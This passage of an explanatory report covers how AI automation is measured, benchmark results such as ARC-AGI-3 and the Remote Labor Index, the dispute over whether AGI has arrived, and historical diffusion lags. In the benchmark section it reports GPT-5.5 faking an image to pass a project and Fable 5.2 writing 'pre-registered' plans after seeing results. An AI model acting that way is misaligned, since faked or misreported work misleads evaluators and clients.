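He considered using GDP growth instead, which is far easier to measure, and he thought AI's impact was probably a more important question than its capabilities. But impact is harder to forecast because it depends on more things. Regulation might hold AI back for decades, and cognitive labour can't replace some physical inputs, such as the materials in a house. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. He also shared Kokotajlo's concern that growth might appear only after AI had become dangerous.

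This choice makes his quantities mostly "not straightforwardly measurable", as he wrote. For example, he estimated that AI at the time could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because valuations of the AI market were $10–100 billion and automating 1% would add about $500 billion a year to GDP. He was inferring what AI could do from what people were paying for it. That inference works if firms quickly take up profitable uses, but the reason for using a conditional measure is that they may not.

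### How researchers measure feasibility

Many estimates of feasible automation start from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks each job into tasks. For *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked human raters and GPT-4 to judge tasks from this database. A task counts as "exposed" if access to a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind ChatGPT) would let a person do it in half the time or less at the same quality. In one version of the measure, a task scores 1 if the LLM alone would save that much time, 0.5 if people would also need software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

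By these ratings, workers could do about 15% of American tasks much faster with an LLM alone, and 47% to 56% with additional software. According to the human raters, the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed rises from 3% with LLMs alone to as much as 49% with additional tools and other kinds of generative AI. The estimates therefore depend heavily on what software is assumed, and the raters had to imagine much of it because it did not exist yet.

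Exposure does not measure automation under any of the four claims. A lawyer who works twice as fast with AI is still doing the work, and Eloundou and colleagues say they do not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Their ratings reflect the LLMs of early 2023 and leave out cost, law and whether anyone wants the tool.

Other writers sometimes leave out these limits. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes the 47–56% as the share of tasks with at least half their subtasks exposed, and uses it to help set a ceiling on how many tasks AI could ever automate. Chen adjusts separately for checking, liability and integration, but the figure being adjusted never measured automation.

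A more direct method is to give AI the work and have experienced people judge the result. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks that consist at least partly of text. Five LLMs from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People who had done that kind of work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager would, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits.

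Across all models and examples, 60% of answers were usable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Legal tasks had the lowest share of usable answers, 49.8%. Success fell slowly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need.

This is good evidence about reliability, but it has limits. The researchers had already used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which an LLM seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, so the results do not describe all work. An average of 60% could also mean either that AI always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the others, or that it succeeds 60% of the time on every task. An employer could hand over many tasks completely in the first case but would have to check everything in the second. The data include at most two examples of each task, so they are not well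 suited to distinguishing these cases. The ratings also exclude the cost of checking.

### How researchers measure use

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced "observed exposure" in 2026 to measure how much of the feasible work people actually do with AI. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They took the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for an LLM, with or without extra software.
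2. They counted a task as covered if records of Claude's use showed enough work-related activity on it.
3. They gave full weight to use in which Claude does the task by itself, and half weight to use in which it assists a person.
4. They averaged the results for each occupation according to the time its workers spend on each task.

Computing and mathematical occupations had a feasibility rating of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Korinek and colleagues report averages of 0.22 for cognitive occupations, 0.01 for other occupations and 0.14 overall.

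A task counts as covered once AI use for it passes the threshold, even if people still do most instances by hand, so an average of 0.14 does not mean that AI does 14% of the work. Korinek and colleagues therefore multiply the 0.14 by a separate estimate of the share of instances done with AI, which they set at 0.10 for the middle of 2026 after looking at surveys of firms. The product is 1.4% of the economy's task instances, which includes work in which AI only assists.

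Observed exposure is too low in other respects. It covers Claude but no competing product, it counts tasks with little use as zero, and the 0.14 figure uses data from late 2025. Because assisted tasks get half weight, a score of 0.33 could mean either that Claude does a third of an occupation's tasks alone or that it assists with two-thirds of them. The records also don't show whether the output was any good.

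Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, a task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully exposed. They thought the rating was probably right, and suggested that legal constraints, software requirements and human checks can all delay the use of AI for feasible tasks. The feasibility ratings can also be too low, since 3% of Claude's observed use was on tasks that the raters had considered infeasible.

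### Whether to ask what AI could do

The main reason to ask what work could be automated is to separate technical progress from politics and habit, which is why Morris and colleagues left deployment out of their levels of AGI. Feasibility can also give earlier warning, because use rises only once people have begun to reorganise their work, and by then a government may have little time left to prepare.

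Nobody can directly observe whether work could be automated, so a judge has to estimate it, and the estimate depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the AI. The share of exposed tasks more than triples if the judge assumes extra software. In tests by Mertens and colleagues, the success rate falls from 60% to 27% if the judge requires better-than-average work. Li and colleagues find that a larger share of automation is worthwhile if firms split the cost of development.

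Adding a condition on profit also makes automatability depend on local circumstances again. If the lawyers in the invented example earned $20 an hour instead of $60, the system would save $19 a contract, and the large company would need about 19 months to recover its $300,000. The company would have much less reason to automate the contracts, even though doing so would be just as feasible technically.

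Measures of use involve arbitrary choices too, such as the half weight for assistance, but other researchers can repeat the calculation from the same records. Slight evidence also suggests that use is more informative about jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower, while feasibility ratings alone showed no such relationship. Because the projections are forecasts, this result shows that two estimates agree but doesn't prove that AI reduces employment.

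A trial can partly establish whether automating a task is feasible. A judge can draw real cases at random, set the quality standard in advance, and count every hour spent on checking and correction. Davidson's one-year limit suggests another test. If AI could readily do a task, a firm that made the change a priority should be using it profitably within about a year, unless the law prevented it. The judge could then look for a few such firms that had succeeded, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

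## Which capability definitions have AI systems met?

By December 2026, AI systems had met the weakest definitions of AGI and scored close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests of reasoning and mathematics. On the most demanding tests built from paid work, even the best system failed more often than it succeeded.

### Near-perfect scores on reasoning and mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

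OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

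The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's features, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

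OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a customer could get from the model. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra could not yet do.

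ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might need far more trial and error to learn a game. But with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best systems. The same model solved only 3% of the open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected, so a near-perfect score on one set of very hard problems is weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

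METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR's definition of AGI includes complex projects that take months, far beyond what these tasks can measure.

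### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test AI on work from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, one of which was to write a report to a police chief on buying new rifles. Expert graders, who didn't know which work was the model's, rated the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than a person's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly all sectors.

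A few weeks later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI), on which the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. RLI consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. A project counts as completed only if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as that of the professional who did the job.

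Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, but their tasks are very different. A GDPval task comes with a brief and all the necessary files, and a model can often answer it with one document. An RLI project took a person 29 hours on average, and the result may be an animated advertisement or a 3D model. A single visible flaw can fail a project. In one, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Claude Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs were crudely rounded and no client would have accepted it as finished work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

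RLI scores have since risen quickly. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 50 each. AI did best at sound effects, logos, reports and data gathering, and worst at projects with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as building plans. RLI leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects lasting months, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

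Project length does not explain which projects AI fails. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Time horizons are based on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. That assumption fits coding fairly well but does not fit RLI's projects, so a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can do 16 hours of an architect's work.

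Whether a system meets a capability definition also depends on how its work is graded. Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A report that satisfies two-thirds of the requirements earns two-thirds of the marks, but an employer may still have to redo it.

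Human graders are expensive, but replacing them with AI can distort the result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% on RLI, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, a grader had to open the 3D file in the right software, a kind of work AI agents still do badly.

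OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain shows progress between the two models, but not how close either is to a professional's performance.

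In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a similar test, APEX-Agents. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks in these tests are too well defined and self-contained.

### How each definition stands

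The table applies this evidence to the main capability definitions.

| Definition | Met by December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | Yes | Earlier versions of ChatGPT and Gemini already qualified |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Undecided | Nobody has fixed the list of cognitive tasks |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Not shown | The best system completes 41.3% of RLI projects, and "most economically valuable work" may include physical work |
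| AGI, METR | Not shown | It includes expert projects lasting months, which none of these tests cover |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It requires full marks on ten abilities, and testing a real-time game was still beyond AI in July |
| Cognitive profile, Burnell and colleagues | Cannot be decided | It has no pass mark |
| AGI, ARC Prize | Not shown | It requires learning any human skill as efficiently as a person |
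| Karnofsky's test about jobs | Not shown | It requires AI to do most of the world's work unaided at roughly human cost |
| Suleyman's $1 million test | Not shown | A plausible business plan is not a profit |

One experiment came close to meeting the definition in the last row. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the business had any customers, partly because he worried that they would pay for a poor product.

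### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

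Two months later, Mollick's answer was "almost". He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition is easier to meet than ARC Prize's, and he acknowledged that it excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He called Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it was excellent at some parts of a task and much worse than people at others.

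The failures in his examples were no longer simple errors. Fable 5.2 wrote an original economics paper on company registration fees that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had asked the model to register its methods publicly in advance, but it kept the plans within the project and wrote some after seeing earlier results. No human had fully checked the findings.

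Much of this dispute is about definitions. Brockman, Marcus and Mollick could agree on every score above and still give different answers, depending on whether they think AGI has to do physical work, complete whole jobs or learn any skill a person can. There is a fairly good case that AI already matches professionals at most short digital tasks with clear instructions, but not at complete freelance projects, at least until a system passes 50% on RLI.

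Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that definitions cause only some of the disagreement over AGI. They noted that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In this case, the main factual uncertainty is how well AI does ordinary work that nobody has prepared as a test, and how much supervision it needs. Researchers could measure both, but a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 would not resolve either question.

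### What a demonstration leaves open

One way to measure reliability is to ask a system the same question several times. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same result, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Even at that accuracy, it would answer more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

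Failures also raise the cost of each success. For the July tests on RLI, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. If every project had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, while clients had paid freelancers an average of about $580. The true cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same allowance would come to about $360 per accepted project. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which projects are good enough to use.

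The RLI results also depend on the harness. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic that reviewed its work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, so some of the rise from 2.5% probably came from a better harness rather than better models. A company that uses a chatbot without this setup may get much worse results.

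Finally, developers and testers choose which tasks to report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices, two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Like the Riemann proof, these results don't show how often the models succeed at such tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a substitute model had worked on them.

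Independent testers also have to choose which fields to cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticised GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing the most expensive models, but it is a poor basis for judging whether AI can do most economically valuable work, because government was one of the areas where Claude did particularly well on GDPval.

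## Why does a new capability take years to spread?

Diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first working demonstration and its wide use. American manufacturers probably first ran machinery with electric motors in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower were on sale from 1885. Yet motors did not supply half the power for factory machinery until about 1919. Most of the delay came from the buildings, power stations and working habits around the motor.

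### How factories switched to electricity

In the nineteenth century, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to each machine (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have gone faster in another order.

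At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

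Unit drive made electricity so valuable. David and Wright (1999) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it let owners build single-storey factories and place machines in the order the work required. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and owners could alter one department without stopping the rest.

All this took more than four decades. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light, as David (1990) reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The motors' share passed 50% around 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. David used electrification as a precedent to try to explain why computers had done little for measured productivity by 1990.

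Productivity also rose late. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions in a few industries.

But electricity was not the only common cause. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Expensive labour probably made owners keener to rebuild, and investment was high throughout the 1920s. The episode is good evidence that a technology can work for decades before it raises productivity, but much weaker evidence that AI will take about 40 years to do so.

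### What causes the delay

**Existing equipment** slows adoption because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose an old factory costs $1 million a year to run (all numbers here are invented), while an electric one would cost $800,000 a year to run plus $300,000 a year for construction. The owner saves $100,000 a year by keeping the old factory, even though the new one is better. The electric one becomes cheaper once the old factory wears out and rebuilding it would add $250,000 a year. AI faces less of this problem, since a company can subscribe to a model without replacing its equipment. But a bank with its records in decades-old software has to make a similar calculation.

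Organisations often have to **reorganise work** before a faster tool makes much difference. If an insurance claim takes 20 days and a clerk spends one hour writing the decision, an AI that writes it instantly still leaves the customer waiting about 20 days. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to change who approves what, which is harder than buying software. Taftville's owners had the same problem when they attached a new motor to the old shafts.

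**Complementary investment** is spending on the other things a technology needs. Factory electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when large regional power stations had made electricity much cheaper. AI needs data centres, connections to company records and systems for checking its output. (Some of this spending never appears in official statistics as investment, which can distort measured productivity.)

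Training takes time even when a technology is simple to use. Hybrid corn seed, which breeders produce by crossing different strains, yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary seed. Farmers already knew how to plant corn, but they doubted the new seed was any good. According to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), almost none of them planted their whole crop with it the first time. A company trying out AI has more to learn than those farmers did, including which mistakes the system makes and how to notice them.

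**Liability and regulation** can hold back a technology that is already profitable. A hospital that lets AI authorise drug refills needs to know who is responsible if a patient is harmed. Until a court or legislature settles this, a cautious hospital will keep a doctor involved. Rules can also change in a technology's favour. Electricity networks expanded partly because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments. Spending more money can shorten most of the other delays, but it does little to speed up court decisions.

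### What decides the speed of adoption

Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its final level. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted such curves to the crop's adoption in American states and farming districts. It summarized the differences between them with three numbers: when adoption began, how quickly it rose and the level at which it stopped.

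Donald Jones developed the method behind modern hybrid corn by 1918, but farmers didn't begin using the seed on a large scale until the early 1930s. Hybrids covered 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama. Alabama lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area's climate, and seed companies started where they expected the most profit. AI may need similar local work. A general model can be available everywhere on the same day, but a version that fits a particular hospital's records and procedures may arrive years later.

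Once good hybrid seed was available, farmers adopted it fastest where it was most profitable. On Griliches's scale, a rate of 1 meant that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of an area's corn land in four years, and a rate of 0.5 meant eight years. The percentage gain in yield was similar everywhere, so farmers with rich land and large fields gained the most corn and switched soonest. He acknowledged that poor farmers tended to have poor land, which makes it hard to separate the effect of profit from that of education or wealth.

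A technology can also stop spreading well short of universal use. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at about 30% to 60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was unprofitable except on better or irrigated land.

Differences between countries are larger still. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This average combines rich and poor countries, and old and new technologies, though they found that newer technologies spread faster. It measures how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long the country then took to use it widely.

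The time a technology takes to reach a country is only part of the lag. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that adoption of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income per person does. These differences matter most for definitions of transformative AI that use world output, such as Nadella's 10% growth, because rapid adoption in the United States might not be enough to meet them if most other countries lag behind.

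### The arithmetic of an S-curve

The usual S-curve is the logistic:

d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here d is the share of possible use that has happened by time t, m is the date when the share reaches 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Rearranging gives a straight line:

ln(d / (1 − d)) = k(t − m)

The left side, called the log odds, rises by k every year. It is −2.20 at 10% adoption and +2.20 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of 4.39, which takes 4.39/k years.

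Korinek and colleagues use a logistic curve for AI adoption in their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. The curve starts from their estimate that people used AI for 10% of suitable task instances in the middle of 2026, and they assume that this share reaches 20%, 40% or 60% by the start of 2030. They use these assumptions to explore what might happen and attach no probabilities to them.

In the middle scenario, the log odds rise by 1.79, from −2.20 to −0.41, in three and a half years. That is 0.51 a year, and at that rate a rise of 4.39 takes 8.6 years. The table repeats this calculation for all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, so the later dates and the durations are our own calculations.

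| Assumed share at the start of 2030 | k | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | End of 2035 | Mid-2045 | 19 years |
| 40% | 0.51 | Late 2030 | Early 2035 | 8.6 years |
| 60% | 0.74 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 | 5.9 years |

For comparison, factory electrification rose from about 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, which implies roughly 30 years from 10% to 90%. Hybrid corn would have taken 4.4 years to make the same rise in an area with a rate of 1. Even the fastest of the three AI curves is slower than this hybrid corn curve, but changing seed is much simpler than reorganising an office.

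The durations depend heavily on the starting share, which nobody has measured directly. If people used AI for 5% of these task instances in 2026, reaching 40% by 2030 would require a steeper curve, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take 6.1 years instead of 8.6. If they used it for 15%, the climb would take 11.6 years.

The curves also assume that adoption eventually reaches 100%. Hybrid corn stopped at 60% in some western areas, and if AI did the same, it would never reach 90% of suitable work. The curves may not be logistic either. Comin and colleagues found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when researchers measure how intensively people use them, which is what the 10% is meant to measure.

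By mid-2027, the three curves would be at about 12%, 16% and 19%. A good survey could begin to distinguish them, but only if it measured how much work people do with AI, and most surveys just measure whether people use it at all.

### How widely people use AI now

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Large firms were more likely to use it, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their own tasks. Such surveys count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one manager who uses it to write emails.

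If firms with 32% of workers use AI, but only for a third of suitable tasks and a third of the instances of each, then AI is involved in less than 4% of all instances of suitable tasks. The two fractions are invented, but they show how little AI could be used even when adoption is 32%.

Surveys of workers show the same gap. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that in late 2024, 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% had used it every working day. They estimated that it assisted with 1% to 5% of all working hours. These figures are two years old and certainly too low for 2026, but they show why simultaneous measures of adoption can differ by a factor of ten or more.

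Large companies have moved further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. "Scaling" means more than a trial, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the work the agents do. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

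Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and they thought most of the transition was probably still to come.

### What happened in software

Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to spread in. The work is digital, developers can try a new tool the day it comes out, and computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation in Massenkoff and McCrory's data. If organisational delays matter even in software, they probably matter more in hospitals and government offices.

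AI has clearly increased activity in software development. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its baseline. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers can review before adding it. The number of pull requests therefore measures work within a project, and it can double without users getting twice as much useful software.

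Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*. If the 180% and 30% increases applied to the same projects, releases per unit of coding activity would fall to about 46% of their previous level (1.3 ÷ 2.8).

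One likely explanation is that even with faster coding, people still have to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and take responsibility for the result. But the gap may overstate the problem, because a release might contain more improvements than it used to, and some of the extra code may lead to releases later. Some of it may also have little value, in which case faster reviewing would not help. The lack of extra downloads fits this possibility, though it could also mean that users already had enough software.

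### Whether AI will remove its own barriers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but people, companies and institutions have to change before they can use the products widely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, and adoption to be particularly slow where errors are dangerous.

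The main reply is that a capable enough AI could do much of the work of putting itself to use, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The AI could read a company's records, write the missing software, learn the existing procedures and train the staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company much as a new employee does. He thought such workers might arrive before companies had finished fitting earlier models into their work, so that AI's economic value would jump rather than rise smoothly.

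This reply is convincing for some delays and weak for others. An AI that can use old software makes replacing that software less urgent, and one that works like an employee requires less reorganisation. But an AI cannot give itself legal permission to prescribe drugs, and a legislature would still have to pass a new law even if the AI drafted it in minutes. The AI also needs chips, electricity and, for physical work, robots. Managers may resist a system that threatens their own jobs, even if it is easy to install.

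Adoption could speed up even if AI removed none of these barriers. Griliches found that farmers switched faster when they had more to gain, and a system that could do an entire job would offer far more than one that saves an hour a week. Older companies would also be under more pressure to adopt AI if new companies built around it began to undercut them.

Some people who expect rapid technical progress still expect slow adoption. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that AI would "get really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly.

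Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are better understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change than as disagreements about the technology. That is partly true here, because each side can choose a precedent that supports it. But the two sides also make different predictions, some of which researchers can test.

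Slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence for either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to continue and Aschenbrenner's argument allows for it until AI can do whole jobs. Recording the hours of human work a company needs to put each new generation of models into use for the same job would be more informative. If AI is removing the barriers to its own adoption, those hours should fall sharply with each generation, and the log odds of intensive use should rise faster every year. If AI is spreading like earlier technologies, companies will still need months to reorganise around better models, and new companies will adopt them much faster than old ones.

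Software could provide an early answer. AI systems are getting better at reviewing and testing code, so if those steps were the main obstacle, software releases should start to catch up with coding activity. If the gap persisted after companies let AI do the reviewing, organisational habits or a lack of demand would be the more likely cause, and a better model can't easily fix either. Comparing the same task under different laws would also help. Suppose two countries had the same model for reading X-rays, but only one required a doctor to check every scan. A wide and lasting difference in use would suggest that the law was slowing adoption.

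## How much growth would widely used AI produce?

Once firms use AI widely, its effect on output depends on how much of the economy's work it affects and how much it saves on each task. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to growth that accelerates without limit.

### The basic formula

Hulten's theorem, from 1978, connects a saving on one task to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task accounts for 1% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the country can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and equipment. In a competitive economy, spending on a task reflects the resources it uses, so the saving frees a tenth of those resources for other uses.

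Korinek and colleagues apply the theorem to AI:

rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task

The share of tasks affected is the part of people's work that AI can do or help with, weighted by pay. Diffusion is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. The gain per task is the fall in the natural logarithm of the task's cost. The formula gives the same result whether AI replaces workers or helps them, although wages depend heavily on which it does.

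In their extreme scenario for the start of 2030, AI affects half of all tasks and people use it for 60% of the instances. The gain per task is 0.8, which makes each instance about 2.2 times as productive. Labour received 60% of income before AI, so:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144

A rise of 0.144 in logs is about 15.5%. If people used AI for only 20% of the instances, the rise would be 0.048, or about 4.9%. Both economies would be classified the same way under a capability definition, because the AI would be equally capable in each.

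The formula gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Growth is faster while AI spreads and improves, then returns to normal unless something else keeps it high.

### One formula and a tenfold disagreement

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this kind of formula to estimate that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs.

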